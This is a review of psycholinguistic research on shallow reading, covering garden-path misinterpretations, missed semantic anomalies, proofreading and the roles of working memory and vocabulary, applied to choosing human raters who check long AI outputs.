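# Individual differences in shallow reading, and what they mean for choosing human raters of long AI outputs

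## What shallow reading is and how it is measured

Shallow reading is reading that leaves part of a text's meaning or grammar unanalysed. The reader forms a coherent interpretation, often without noticing a problem, but it may differ in detail from what the text says. Psychologists have studied shallow reading since at least the early 1980s, mostly in university students. They have also examined whether some people read this way more than others, focusing mainly on older adults, people who can hold little in mind while they read, less skilled readers, and people reading in a second language.

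Companies that build AI models pay human raters to judge the models' outputs, and use those judgments to train or evaluate the models. A rater reading a long answer may approve a sentence they have misread. For example, an answer about a painkiller might contain "no fewer than eight tablets a day" instead of "no more than eight". The topic and number are right, and a rater who expects a dose limit may well read one there. If some kinds of reader make this mistake much more often than others, an employer could in principle take that into account when recruiting or screening raters. Whether the evidence would justify doing so depends on what the experiments measure.

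Good-enough processing is reading that stops at an interpretation that is adequate for the reader's purpose but may not match what the sentence says. In *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) point out that people rarely have to prove that they understood an utterance accurately. Usually they only need to reply sensibly or nod at the right moment. Most theories of comprehension assume that people who read "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars" eventually work out who has the binoculars, helped by knowing that singers seldom need them. Ferreira and Patson suggest that readers may never work this out, because nothing they need to do depends on it.

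Shallow processing, the broader term, means incomplete analysis of the meaning or structure of a text, and it covers both missed errors and misread sentences. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, distinguishes the process, in which a reader does less work than the text would allow, from its product, an interpretation that may leave some questions open. For example, "Every kid is up a tree" could describe one tree with all the children in it or a separate tree for each child. A reader who never decides between them loses nothing until the number of trees matters. Shallow reading does harm when the task needs the missing detail, as checking an AI answer often does, but it is not a defect in itself.

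### Misread sentences

The best-known evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which readers first analyze in a way that later words show to be wrong. Bohan gives the example "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Most readers first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed", but then have to make it the subject of "played", which otherwise has none. Since "dressed" then has no object, they should also conclude that Anna dressed herself. To test this, the experimenter asks, "Did Anna dress the baby?" The correct answer is no. A "yes" indicates a lingering misinterpretation, a belief the reader has kept from the abandoned first analysis.

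Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) ran the founding experiments in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*. Until then, most theorists had assumed that readers either fully correct their first reading of a garden-path sentence or fail to understand it. In one experiment, 24 students read sentences like "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". When asked whether the steak fell to the floor, they correctly said yes about 88% of the time, so they had evidently found a subject for "fell". But they also wrongly said yes 62% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed the steak.

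Taken alone, that 62% is weak evidence of misreading, because a reader who knows that Harry is chewing and sees a steak mentioned could reasonably guess that he is chewing the steak. When the clauses came in the opposite order, which removes the garden path, students still said yes 49% of the time. A person inclined to say yes would also produce much the same pattern without misreading anything, since "yes" was always correct for the question about the steak falling and always wrong for the question about Harry chewing.

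The last two experiments, with 16 students each, largely resolve both worries. Half the sentences used verbs such as "dress", "bathe" and "shave". When these verbs have no object, the person does the action to himself or herself, which rules out the kind of guess that works for Harry and his steak. The other half used ordinary verbs such as "hunt" and "write". Each sentence also had a version with no garden path, made by reversing the clauses in one experiment and by adding a comma after the first verb in the other.

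| Wrong "yes" answers in Christianson and colleagues | "Dress"-type verbs | "Hunt"-type verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path (clause-order experiment) | 66% | 75% |
| Same sentence, clauses reversed | 13% | 49% |
| Garden path (comma experiment) | 57% | 72% |
| Same sentence with a comma | 12% | 42% |

Adding a comma cut the error rate for "dress"-type verbs by about 45 percentage points. Since the words and the question stayed the same, a habit of saying yes cannot explain the difference. For "hunt"-type verbs, the comma cut the error rate by 30 points, and many of the remaining errors probably came from ordinary guessing about what people hunt or write. The error rate of roughly 70% for those verbs therefore overstates how often people misread the grammar, and the rate of roughly 60% for "dress"-type verbs is a better measure.

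Readers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In the comma experiment, their average confidence after a "dress"-type garden-path sentence, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 3.14 for wrong answers and 3.12 for right ones. If the same holds for raters, asking how sure they are would do little to expose this kind of mistake.

Two other features of the sentences affected the error rate. When students read at their own pace, a longer stretch of text before the correction ("the deer that was brown and graceful" in place of "the deer") raised the error rate from 20% to 38%. Students also made more errors when the misreading was plausible. They more often believed that Bill hunted the deer when it ran into the woods (36%) than when it paced in a zoo (21%).

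Some researchers objected that the question might itself revive the first analysis and confuse readers who had understood the sentence. Ferreira and Patson answer with a study, still in progress when they wrote, in which people recalled similar sentences without any yes/no question. Most people recalled the sentence as meaning that Mary bathed the baby, so the misreading seems to exist before anyone asks about it.

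Christianson and colleagues studied readers in general, but their figures also hint at differences between people. In the last two experiments, each student saw only six garden-path sentences with "dress"-type verbs. If all students had been equally likely to make an error, chance would have given their error rates a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 31 points in one experiment and 36 in the other, which is more than chance would produce. Some of that variation may reflect differences in how readily students answer yes, and six sentences make a very short test of any one person.

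### Missed anomalies and changed words

Anomaly detection tests whether readers notice a word that makes no sense in its text. The standard example comes from Barton and Sanford (1993), and Bohan reproduces it in full. A tourist flight from Vienna to Barcelona develops engine trouble and crashes on the border between France and Spain. The story ends: "The authorities were trying to decide where to bury the survivors." The experimenter then asks participants where the survivors should be buried. Those who propose a country have usually missed that survivors are alive. The experimenter counts the anomaly as noticed if participants mention it in their answer or say in an interview straight afterwards that they saw it.

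How many people notice the problem depends heavily on the wording and the story. In one comparison, 66% noticed it with "survivors", but only 23% with "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself. In another, 33% noticed it when the story was about a plane crash and 80% when it was about a collision between two cyclists. Barton and Sanford proposed that readers first check roughly whether a word suits the situation, and analyse it further mainly when it does not. The word "survivors" suits an air disaster but looks odd in a story about bicycles. A wrong word that suits its topic is therefore harder to catch than one that clashes with it, which is a problem for anyone checking fluent prose.

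Readers can miss an error even when they have read the wrong word aloud. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson had people read aloud the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Noah built the ark, but people missed the error 81% of the time. Warnings have limited effect. Reder and Kusbit told one group to answer literally and report any distorted question, and these readers still found the distortions hard to detect. Because people can't notice an error if they don't know the relevant fact, researchers usually test that knowledge afterwards and count a miss only when the person knew the right answer.

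In text-change detection, a person reads a short text twice and reports any word that changed. Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, in *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, modelled the task on picture experiments in which viewers overlook large changes to a scene. In one passage, the police have arrested a man with a hat, and on the second reading "hat" is replaced by "cap" or "dog". People notice the change to "dog" more often. The proposed explanation is that a reader who stored only something like "headgear" the first time has nothing in memory that conflicts with "cap".

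Readers also catch more changes to words that the passage emphasises, for instance when an earlier sentence raises the question of which man got into trouble. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* that the amount of detail a reader keeps about a word depends on this emphasis. The task can be too easy to separate careful readers from careless ones. In *Change detection*, a study of English and French, readers in the single-language group caught nearly every change in every condition.

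### Proofreading for meaning

Proofreading comes closest to what a rater does. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people seven minutes to proofread each of four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammatical errors and eight errors of meaning. To make the errors of meaning, Shafto replaced a word with one that reversed the sense, or swapped two words within a sentence. For example, a passage about language had "many" and "few" swapped in "To stretch these many elements to cover these few needs". The sentence's spelling and grammar are correct, so a reader can find the error only by working out what the passage is arguing.

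In passages with unmarked errors, Shafto's participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammatical errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. Scores varied more from person to person for meaning than for spelling. The 39% is low, given that participants knew the text contained errors and had plenty of time. However, it combines noticing an error with fixing it, and a rater often needs only to notice. To separate the two, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics in half of the passages, so that participants only had to correct them.

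### Memory span and reading skill

To find out who reads shallowly, researchers combine these tasks with tests of the readers. They often test working memory, the limited ability to hold information in mind while processing more. In a reading span test, the person reads a set of unrelated sentences, usually aloud, and then recalls the last word of each. In Daneman and Carpenter's original 1980 version, the sets grow from two sentences to six, with three sets at each size. The score is the largest size at which the person recalls every final word in at least two of the three sets. Many later studies instead count all the words recalled, which gives a finer scale.

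Researchers measure reading skill with questions about passages, vocabulary items or other tests of word knowledge. Someone with a large vocabulary can still forget the final words of five sentences in a reading span test. In Shafto's sample, the group with clearly higher vocabulary scores had slightly shorter spans for repeating strings of digits, a simpler memory test. The two kinds of test overlap, though, because a reading span test involves reading, and a fluent reader may have more attention to spare for remembering the words. A link between reading span and shallow reading therefore does not by itself show that memory is responsible.

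The four measures of shallow reading may also rank people differently, because they require different skills. Answering correctly about Anna requires dropping an interpretation that was reasonable a moment earlier. Noticing the survivors requires recalling what a familiar word means without a prompt from the story. Detecting text changes depends partly on memory for wording, and proofreading requires searching for minutes at a time. A finding that older adults do worse on one task, for example, may therefore not hold for the others. Even on a single task, a person's scores may not be stable from one occasion to the next.

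Researchers have offered three main explanations for why people differ. The first is that some readers run short of working memory when a sentence is demanding. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues tested a related idea in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, which examined whether readers miss more word changes in harder sentences. The second is that readers differ in their knowledge of the language. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) support this view in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, where they found that less skilled readers had particular difficulty reporting contradictory phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants". The third is that people differ mostly in how much effort they choose to spend. If so, a reader with an excellent memory and a large vocabulary could still fail to notice a wrong dose.

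## The view that limited working memory causes shallow reading

One explanation of shallow reading is that some readers run out of working memory. A reader has to hold the start of a sentence in mind while analysing the rest, and someone who cannot do both may settle for an incomplete analysis. If this is right, a short memory test could help an employer find raters who are less likely to misread.

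### The capacity theory

Daneman and Carpenter based their 1980 reading span test on the idea that reading and remembering compete for the same capacity, so efficient readers have more room left to store the final word of each sentence. Span scores correlated with scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and with how well people answered questions about a text. Burgoyne et al. describe a 1996 meta-analysis of 77 studies, which found that tests combining storage with processing predict reading comprehension better than tests of storage alone. The link is strongest when the processing involves words, but tests that use other material also predict comprehension, so the link does not arise only because people read during the span test.

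Just and Carpenter developed the idea into a full theory in *A capacity theory of comprehension* (1992). They proposed that storing words and analysing them both use up activation, and that the total available differs from person to person. A reader with a large supply can consider what is plausible while working out the grammar, but a reader with less may be unable to do both fully.

The theory can be applied to the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute played in the crib":

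1. The reader takes "the baby" as the object of "dressed". They keep that analysis active through "that was small and cute" while waiting for the main clause.
2. The reader reaches "played", which has no subject. To find one, they have to remember the earlier words and change the analysis at the same time, so this is where they need the most capacity.
3. The reader makes "the baby" the subject of "played". The sentence now has a main clause and a sensible meaning.
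4. "Dressed" has lost its object, so the reader should conclude that Anna dressed herself. Nothing later in the sentence prompts this step, and a reader with no capacity to spare may stop before reaching it. They will then believe both that the baby played and that Anna dressed the baby.

This account fits the 2001 finding that students made more errors when a longer description of the deer came before the correction. If it is right, people with low spans should make more errors than those with high spans, especially after garden-path sentences, because only those need reanalysis. Giving people something extra to remember should have a similar effect to a low span.

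### Younger and older readers

Older adults tend to have lower reading spans than students, so comparing the two groups is one way to test the theory. *Younger and Older Adults' “Good-Enough” Interpretations of Garden-Path Sentences* (Christianson, Williams and colleagues, 2006) compared students at Michigan State University with local people aged about 75 on average. The older adults had better vocabulary scores. Participants answered a yes/no question after each sentence had disappeared from the screen.

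In Experiment 1a, 24 people in each age group read sentences at their own pace. They saw 12 sentences with "hunt"-type verbs and 12 with "dress"-type verbs, mixed in with 92 others. Half of these 24 sentences were garden-path sentences, and the other half had the clauses reversed. Garden paths increased wrong "yes" answers by about the same amount in both age groups. Older adults agreed more often that the man hunted the deer, with or without a garden path. For "dress"-type verbs, the groups did not differ.

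The older adults had taken longer over the sentences, especially the garden paths, which might have hidden a difficulty. Experiment 1b, with another 24 people in each group, therefore limited the reading time. Students saw each sentence for the average time students had needed in Experiment 1a, and older adults had 1.6 seconds more. The results were the same as in Experiment 1a.

One possible reason for the extra "yes" answers is that older adults guess more from general knowledge. Experiment 2, again with 24 people in each group, tested this with "hunt"-type verbs only. Half the sentences made the guess implausible by putting the deer in a zoo, as the 2001 study had done. Both groups said "yes" less often to these, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Neither a longer description of the deer nor the garden path itself widened the gap.

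In these three experiments, older adults did not cling to the abandoned analysis more than students did, even after holding it for longer. These results also count against a different explanation, that older adults have trouble suppressing ideas they no longer need.

In Experiment 3, 57 students and 59 older adults read sentences with "dress"-type verbs and answered questions like "Did Anna dress herself?", to which the correct answer was now yes. When there was no garden path, the two groups were equally accurate. After garden paths, students were right about 70% of the time, while older adults did no better than chance. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the garden path affected older adults more than students. A general habit of saying yes cannot explain the results, because it would have raised the older adults' scores.

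Christianson and colleagues explain the whole pattern by what people remember after the sentence is gone. They suggest that older adults rely more on the gist and less on the exact wording. For the hunting sentence, a reader might remember both that the man hunted the deer and that he hunted something. These are compatible, so the gist gives the reader no reason to answer no. For the Anna sentence, the gist may be enough to suggest that she did not dress the baby, but to confirm that she dressed herself, the reader has to go back to the grammar, which by then means reconstructing the sentence from memory. In a separate test in Experiment 1b, older adults picked the exact sentence they had seen from two similar ones 70% of the time and students did so 84% of the time, which supports the idea that older adults remembered less of the wording.

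### What the span correlations show

Participants also took a reading span test, scored as the number of words recalled out of 45. If limited working memory causes shallow reading, people with higher spans should give fewer wrong "yes" answers in the first three experiments and more correct ones in Experiment 3.

| Correlation with reading span after garden paths | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
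| Experiments 1a and 1b: wrong "yes", "hunt"-type verbs | −.19 | −.42 |
| Experiments 1a and 1b: wrong "yes", "dress"-type verbs | −.24 | −.44 |
| Experiment 2: wrong "yes", plausible, long description | −.13 | −.37 |
| Experiment 2: wrong "yes", plausible, short description | −.16 | −.02 |
| Experiment 2: wrong "yes", implausible, long description | −.11 | −.43 |
| Experiment 2: wrong "yes", implausible, short description | −.11 | −.47 |
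| Experiment 3: correct "yes" to "Did Anna dress herself?" | .02 | .48 |

Among older adults, the correlations are mostly in the direction the capacity theory predicts, and several are fairly large for a psychological test, but they are imprecise. The correlation of −.44 comes from 48 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about −.64 to −.18. Even if that estimate is exact, span accounts for only about 19% of the variation in errors.

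The contrast between age groups is also less certain than it looks. In Experiments 1a and 1b, chance could easily produce the difference between the correlations for younger and older adults. Experiment 2 had 24 people per group, so a correlation had to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, and a modest link among the students would probably have gone undetected. Only Experiment 3 has a contrast (.02 against .48) that is clearly larger than chance would produce.

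Span also poorly explains why the age groups differed. In Experiment 2, older adults recalled an average of 35.0 words and students 36.4, which was not a significant difference, yet older adults gave more wrong "yes" answers. In Experiment 3, the difference in span was larger, at 3.4 words. If span had the same effect between the age groups as it did among the older adults, that difference would account for roughly half of the difference in accuracy.

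Finally, a correlation cannot show that low span causes the errors. Older adults with low spans may also be the oldest in their group, in worse health, or less used to taking tests. In Experiments 1a and 1b, their spans also correlated with wrong answers on sentences without a garden path (−.29 for "hunt"-type verbs and −.26 for "dress"-type verbs). Those sentences need no reanalysis, so at least part of the link probably comes from something more general, such as how well people remember a sentence or how carefully they consider the question. Conway and Engle also say in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity* that the causes of the link between working memory and comprehension are unclear.

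### During reading or afterwards

Caplan and Waters argued in 1999 that the capacity theory is wrong about which stage of comprehension working memory limits. In their view, people work out the grammar of a sentence using resources that span tests do not measure. They use general working memory later, when they apply the meaning to answer a question or carry out a task. As evidence, Caplan and Waters found in 2001 that complex grammar slowed older and younger adults by similar amounts, although the older adults scored lower on span tests.

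DeDe, Caplan and colleagues tested this in 2004 with a statistical model linking age, working memory, processing difficulty during the sentence, and comprehension afterwards. Working memory accounted for part of the relationship between age and later comprehension, but not for the relationship between age and difficulty during the sentence. Christianson and colleagues think their own results fit this pattern. Garden-path sentences affected both age groups similarly until a question required people to recover the exact structure, when the older adults did worse.

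Other evidence suggests that memory also matters during reading. *Aging effects and working memory in garden-path sentence comprehension*, a conference report, describes two experiments in which 35 older and 36 younger adults read sentences a few words at a time. Both groups slowed down at the word that revealed the garden path, but older adults slowed down more. In one experiment, older adults' spans predicted the size of this slowdown. In the other, which used sentences like the one about hunting the deer, the predictor was a model that combined all the cognitive tests, so the result does not isolate span. Someone who pauses at "played" may also be successfully correcting their first interpretation, so a slowdown does not show that they misread the sentence.

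It is also unclear whether readers abandon the reanalysis, as step 4 of the capacity account assumes. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) argue that readers build the correct structure but fail to erase the old one. They tracked students' eye movements over sentences including one that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". A reader who has correctly made the mother the subject of "grew" should stumble at "himself". Slattery and colleagues concluded from how students read that word that they had built the right structure. However, this tests whether readers found a subject for the second verb, and the 2001 experiments had already shown that most do. It does not directly test whether they stopped treating the mother as the object of "telephoned".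 It also does not rule out a role for working memory, since erasing an old analysis may take capacity too.

Caplan and Waters's view implies that memory may matter less for raters when the text stays visible. In *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax*, native speakers answered questions about difficult sentences that stayed on the screen, with no time limit. They made many errors, but scores on operation span, a test in which people do sums while remembering a list, had no significant effect, except possibly for one type of sentence. Raters can usually reread an AI answer too, so a low span may handicap them less than the experiments with disappearing sentences suggest.

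### Adding a memory load

Experimenters cannot change people's memory span, but they can give them more to remember while they read. If the extra load increases misreading, that is better evidence that limited working memory causes misreading than a correlation between memory span and misreading. Cooper (2017) used this method at the University of Oxford in *Are interpretations of syntactic ambiguities under working memory load "good-enough"?*, while recording eye movements. Some of the sentences between the test items contained a word in capitals. People under load had to remember the latest two of these words, and occasional questions checked whether they had.

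In the first experiment, 54 students and recent graduates read single sentences, with 26 of the participants under load. The load did not affect how many questions they answered correctly. However, garden paths added 139 milliseconds to reading time on the critical verb for people under load, compared with 59 milliseconds for the others. Much of the extra time went on rereading. People under load therefore seem to have needed more work to reach the same understanding, and they were free to do that work.

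The second experiment, with 58 people, added another sentence after each garden path. For example, after "While the father changed the baby that was cuddly played with its toys", people read that the father had to finish changing his clothes. Remembering two words again made no difference to accuracy. In a third experiment, 31 people read the same passages while remembering four words. They answered 62.5% of questions correctly after garden paths, compared with 75% in the second experiment. When a comma prevented the garden path, they did as well as people in the second experiment.

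| Correct answers in Cooper's experiments, "dress"-type verbs | Garden path | With comma |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, no load or two words | 89% | 94% |
| Two sentences, no load or two words | 75% | 88% |
| Two sentences, four words | 62.5% | 90% |
| Four sentences, no load | 73% | 80% |

This is the best evidence for the capacity theory, because the load harmed comprehension only where readers had to reanalyse the sentence. But the comparison between loads was not fully randomised, because Cooper recruited the people who remembered four words for a separate experiment. The difference between remembering four words and remembering two also fell just short of statistical significance, although garden paths clearly affected the four-word group more than the group with no load.

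The kind of material people have to remember may matter as well as the amount. Cooper cites other experiments in which comprehension suffered when people had to remember words similar to those in the sentence. Some researchers take this to mean that readers struggle because they confuse similar items in memory, not because they run out of a general memory capacity. If so, two people with the same working memory span could differ in how easily they mix up the names or figures in a long answer.

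The table also shows that people did worse when the garden path came in a longer text. They answered 89% of the questions correctly with one sentence but only 75% with two, even though the second sentence made the meaning clear. The experiments used different people and slightly different sentences, so the comparison is loose. Longer texts put more strain on memory, but they may also lead people to read each sentence less carefully because they expect the next one to help. Cooper favours the second explanation. In the four-sentence passages, people also tended to do worse when a later sentence kept the misreading plausible (after garden paths, 68% correct, against 76% when the later sentence was neutral), though the evidence for an effect specific to garden paths was weak.

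Even so, these readers made far fewer errors than the students in the 2001 experiments, who wrongly said yes to about 60% of questions after garden paths with "dress"-type verbs. For single sentences, the Oxford readers did so about 11% of the time. Cooper suggests this is partly because the Oxford participants were skilled readers and partly because they could reread, which participants in the earlier experiments were told not to do.

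Cooper also gave the single sentences to 30 university-educated adults with an average age of 74. Like the older adults in the 2006 experiments, they did worse than the younger group on "hunt"-type verbs (64% correct, against 74%). The two groups scored almost the same on "dress"-type verbs, but this difference between verb types fell just short of significance. Remembering two words did not lower the older adults' comprehension. However, they recalled the right word only 62.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the younger group, so some may have maintained their comprehension by neglecting the memory task.

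### Newer tests of memory span

Cooper returned to reading span in an experiment with 73 students. They read two-sentence passages without knowing they would be tested on them, took a reading span test for about ten minutes, and then judged whether new sentences accurately paraphrased the passages. For garden-path passages, they did no better than chance at rejecting false paraphrases such as "Emma was undressing her baby". Students with higher spans were more accurate overall, with a correlation of .24, but their advantage was no greater for garden-path passages than for passages with a comma. This suggests that they remembered the texts better in general.

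The students with the highest spans also spent longest on the critical part of the garden-path sentences, at about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for those with the lowest. This doesn't quite fit a shortage of capacity, because readers who find reanalysis hard should need more time for it. In one earlier study that Cooper describes, low-span readers reread garden-path sentences more often, but in another, on a different type of ambiguity, high-span readers reread more. High-span readers may spend longer because they have more capacity, but they may also simply be trying harder.

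Researchers can also look for a cause by training working memory. Novick and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who improved with practice on a memory-updating task, similar to the one Cooper used as a load, also got better at answering questions about garden-path sentences. Training on other tasks did not have this effect. But the comparison depends on who improved, and those who improved most may also have been the most motivated.

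Other recent work is mixed. *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences*, a study of dyslexia, cites earlier results from the same researchers, in which comprehension of garden-path sentences was much more closely related to working memory than to processing speed. It also cites several studies in which verbal intelligence best predicted how well people understood complex sentences. *Cognitive Control Facilitates Attentional Disengagement during Second Language Comprehension* tracked where people looked while interpreting sentences. Monolinguals with higher operation spans looked at the wrong goal less often, while bilinguals with higher spans looked at it slightly more often. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that span works the same way for every group of raters.

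All of this evidence concerns how people interpret sentences. No published study appears to have tested whether people with low reading spans miss more altered words in text-change detection tasks.

Even where working memory span predicts comprehension, it may be a proxy for knowledge of the language. *When High-Capacity Readers Slow Down and Low-Capacity Readers Speed Up* describes a study by Van Dyke and colleagues in which vocabulary, once they included it in the analysis, showed the same effects that earlier work had attributed to working memory.

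## The view that language knowledge and reading skill matter more

If span scores partly reflect how well people know the language, that knowledge may be what prevents misreading. A vocabulary or reading test would then pick out careful raters better than a memory test.

MacDonald and Christiansen made this case against the capacity theory in 2002. They argued that a reading span test is itself a language test. Someone who has read a lot recognises words and sentence structures with little effort, and so does well both on the span test and on questions about a text. If so, practice can explain why the two scores are correlated, even if readers don't differ in capacity.

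Readers find "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" harder than "The banker that praised the barber climbed the mountain". According to the capacity theory, the first is harder because readers have to hold "the banker" in mind while they work out who praised whom. According to the experience account, it is harder because they have had less practice with its word order, and reading more would make it easier.

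A related idea, associated with the reading researcher Charles Perfetti, concerns the quality of word knowledge, or how precisely a reader knows a word's spelling, sound and meaning. For example, two people may recognise "hypotension" as a word about blood pressure, but only one may be sure that it means low pressure. The other could easily miss the mistake if an AI answer used it to mean high pressure.

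### Knowledge and missed anomalies

Some of the best evidence that knowledge matters comes from experiments that made some of the relevant knowledge easier to recall. In a 1996 study that Bohan describes, Kamas, Reder and Ayers asked people an extra question before a distorted one, such as the one about Moses and the ark. "What sea did Moses part?" brings to mind a difference between Moses and Noah, and after questions like it, people detected 70% of the distortions. "What religions study the story of Moses?" brings to mind something they share, and after questions like it, people detected 59%, about the same as after irrelevant questions (58%).

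In an earlier study, Reder and Cleeremans gave people the correct facts to read beforehand. This made their correct answers faster but did not help them detect more distortions. Evidently, readers need to think of the particular detail that rules out the wrong word, as well as know the fact.

Barton and Sanford's burial story fits this explanation. When they replaced "survivors" with "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", fewer readers noticed the problem, even though injured people shouldn't be buried either. When other people defined the four words, they mentioned being alive only for "survivors". Readers are more likely to notice a conflict with the story when they can easily recall the part of the word's meaning that causes it.

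These experiments changed the wording or the preceding question, so they do not show that some people are better at this than others. Hannon and Daneman looked for such differences in 2001, using questions like one about a liner that an iceberg sank in the Pacific (the *Titanic* sank in the Atlantic). People who scored low on a test of retrieving and reasoning with stored knowledge had more trouble when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. Working memory also mattered, as people with more of it were better at detecting anomalies when the context was strongly supportive.

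### Phrases that contradict themselves

In 2004, Hannon and colleagues used Barton and Sanford's task to compare skilled and less skilled readers, as measured by the Nelson-Denny, a standard American reading test. According to Bohan, high scorers were particularly good at noticing phrases that contradict themselves, while lower scorers seemed to rely more on the general situation. Hannon and colleagues found the same difficulty among less skilled readers in their 2007 eye-movement study.

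One of their sentences shows why these phrases are hard. In it, Amanda is "bouncing all over" after taking too many "tranquillizing sedatives". That phrase makes sense on its own, but sedatives would not make her bounce. If the phrase is instead "tranquillizing stimulants", the last word fits her behaviour but contradicts the word before it. A reader who checks only whether "stimulants" fits the story will miss this contradiction, because noticing it requires combining the meanings of the two words.

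Barton and Sanford gave much the same explanation for why so few readers objected to burying the "surviving dead", a result that Daneman and Hannon later replicated.

The word-knowledge account could explain why less skilled readers do worse. If a reader has only a vague sense of "tranquillizing", the word will not clash strongly with "stimulants", and the reader will rely on the story about Amanda to interpret the phrase. However, a low reading score can also reflect poor memory or concentration, and someone who reads carelessly in the experiment may have taken the reading test carelessly too. The finding links missed contradictions to reading skill in general but does not show which part of that skill is responsible.

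### When an anomaly registers

When readers in the 2007 study missed an anomaly, their eye movements were much like those for a normal phrase. Readers who later reported the anomalous phrase spent no longer on it than usual when they first reached it, but they spent longer when they looked back at it. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* similarly reports that anomalies disrupted eye movements only when people reported noticing them.

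It therefore seems unlikely that people who miss an anomaly usually sense that something is wrong and let it pass. Reder and Kusbit found that people spent longer on distorted words they missed than on those they reported, so people who miss a distortion aren't simply skipping the word. An employer who records raters' reading times can't assume that slower raters catch more mistakes.

Reading times can also change without any change in the reader's skill. *Reading Skill Text-Based Manipulation of The Coherence Threshold* reports three experiments by Sonia, Mills and O'Brien, each with 48 students. The students read stories line by line, and some stories said that Moses, rather than Noah, took the animals on the ark. The students usually slowed down only on the sentence after the mistake. But if the story had contradicted itself earlier, for instance by having a man plan his next Bible class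 at a church that offered none, they slowed down on the mistaken sentence itself.

The same thing happened when the earlier contradiction was about newspapers rather than the Bible, and when six extra lines separated the two problems. The first mistake seems to have made the students more alert. Sonia and colleagues did not ask them to report errors, so the slower reading does not show how many noticed that Moses was wrong. But it suggests that how soon readers react to an error depends partly on what they have just read.

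### Testing vocabulary against memory span

Many studies of comprehension test only university students and measure only memory span. When span is the only measure, the effects of any ability correlated with it are attributed to span. To separate these abilities, Van Dyke, Johns and Kukona (2014) gave 24 tests to 65 native English speakers aged 16 to 24 for *Low working memory capacity is only spuriously related to poor reading comprehension*. They recruited people from the local community who were not heading for university, through adult education centres, newspaper advertisements and posters. Scores on one reading comprehension test ranged from third-grade level to well beyond high school.

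The tests covered word recognition, spelling, vocabulary, comprehension, memory and IQ. In the vocabulary test, people matched spoken words to pictures. The span test also used spoken sentences, so difficulty with reading print could not directly lower the span score.

Van Dyke and colleagues wanted to compare the capacity theory with an interference account, which holds that readers keep very little of a sentence active in memory, whatever their span. On this account, when readers reach a verb, they have to retrieve the earlier words that go with it, and they may retrieve the wrong ones if several would fit. One piece of evidence is that "The banker that John praised climbed the mountain" is easier than the same sentence with "the barber" in place of "John". The structure and the number of people are the same, but a name is harder to confuse with "the banker".

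Their experiment worked as follows:

1. On half the trials, people memorised three words, such as "table", "sink" and "truck". On the others, they had nothing to memorise.
2. They read a sentence phrase by phrase. One began "It was the boat that the guy who lived by the sea sailed". In another version, "fixed" replaced "sailed".
3. They answered a yes/no question about the sentence.
4. They typed the three words if they had memorised any.

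A person can fix a table, a sink or a truck but cannot sail one. If readers confuse similar items in memory, the three words should disrupt reading more when the verb is "fixed" than when it is "sailed". The capacity theory does not predict this difference, because people remember three words and read the same structure either way.

Memorising words lowered accuracy overall. The extra harm from words that matched the verb was not significant for the group as a whole, but it was greater for people with low spans and for people with low scores on nine other tests, including vocabulary and IQ. These abilities overlapped heavily. Span correlated with both vocabulary (.63) and IQ (.61).

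To deal with the overlap, Van Dyke and colleagues removed from each test score the part that IQ could predict, then checked whether the rest still predicted who suffered from interference. The larger the number in the table, the more low scorers suffered compared with high scorers.

| Test | Link with interference | After removing IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.71 (p < .001) | 0.49 (p = .02) |
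| Gates–MacGinitie reading test | 0.64 (p = .006) | 0.26 (p = .27) |
| Understanding spoken passages | 0.61 (p = .003) | 0.34 (p = .10) |
| Memory span | 0.50 (p = .03) | 0.15 (p = .51) |

Only vocabulary remained statistically significant. It was also significant in a second analysis that included all the abilities at once but had complete results for only 50 people. IQ also predicted interference in that analysis, but span again did not.

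All the words in the sentences were common, so people with low vocabulary scores presumably knew them. Van Dyke and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary test shows how distinct a person's word knowledge is, and that less distinct knowledge makes it harder to work out afterwards whether the guy fixed the boat or one of the other things. But their example question, "Did the guy live by the sea?", is about a different part of the sentence, so a wrong answer would not show that the reader had confused the boat with the truck.

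People with less reading experience also sped up more than the others when they had words to memorise. They may have been hurrying to the recall test before they forgot the words, and so paid less attention to the sentence. Some of the errors could therefore come from what people chose to concentrate on.

### What the statistical controls can prove

The phrase "only spuriously related" in the paper's title overstates the results. Once IQ was removed, span had no significant link with interference, but it still predicted how many questions people answered correctly overall. With IQ removed, the statistical model gives an accuracy of about 79% for someone with an average span and 73% for someone whose span was one standard deviation lower. When all the abilities were analysed together, span still predicted overall accuracy, while vocabulary was not a significant predictor. Someone choosing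 raters would care about overall accuracy at least as much as about interference from a memorised list.

The results also don't establish that vocabulary predicts interference better than span does. After removing IQ, the estimates were 0.49 for vocabulary and 0.15 for span, each with a standard error of a little over 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 24 tests, about one result would also be expected to fall below p = .05 by chance. Vocabulary had the strongest link to interference before IQ was removed too, which makes a fluke less likely, but testing another group of people would be a better check.

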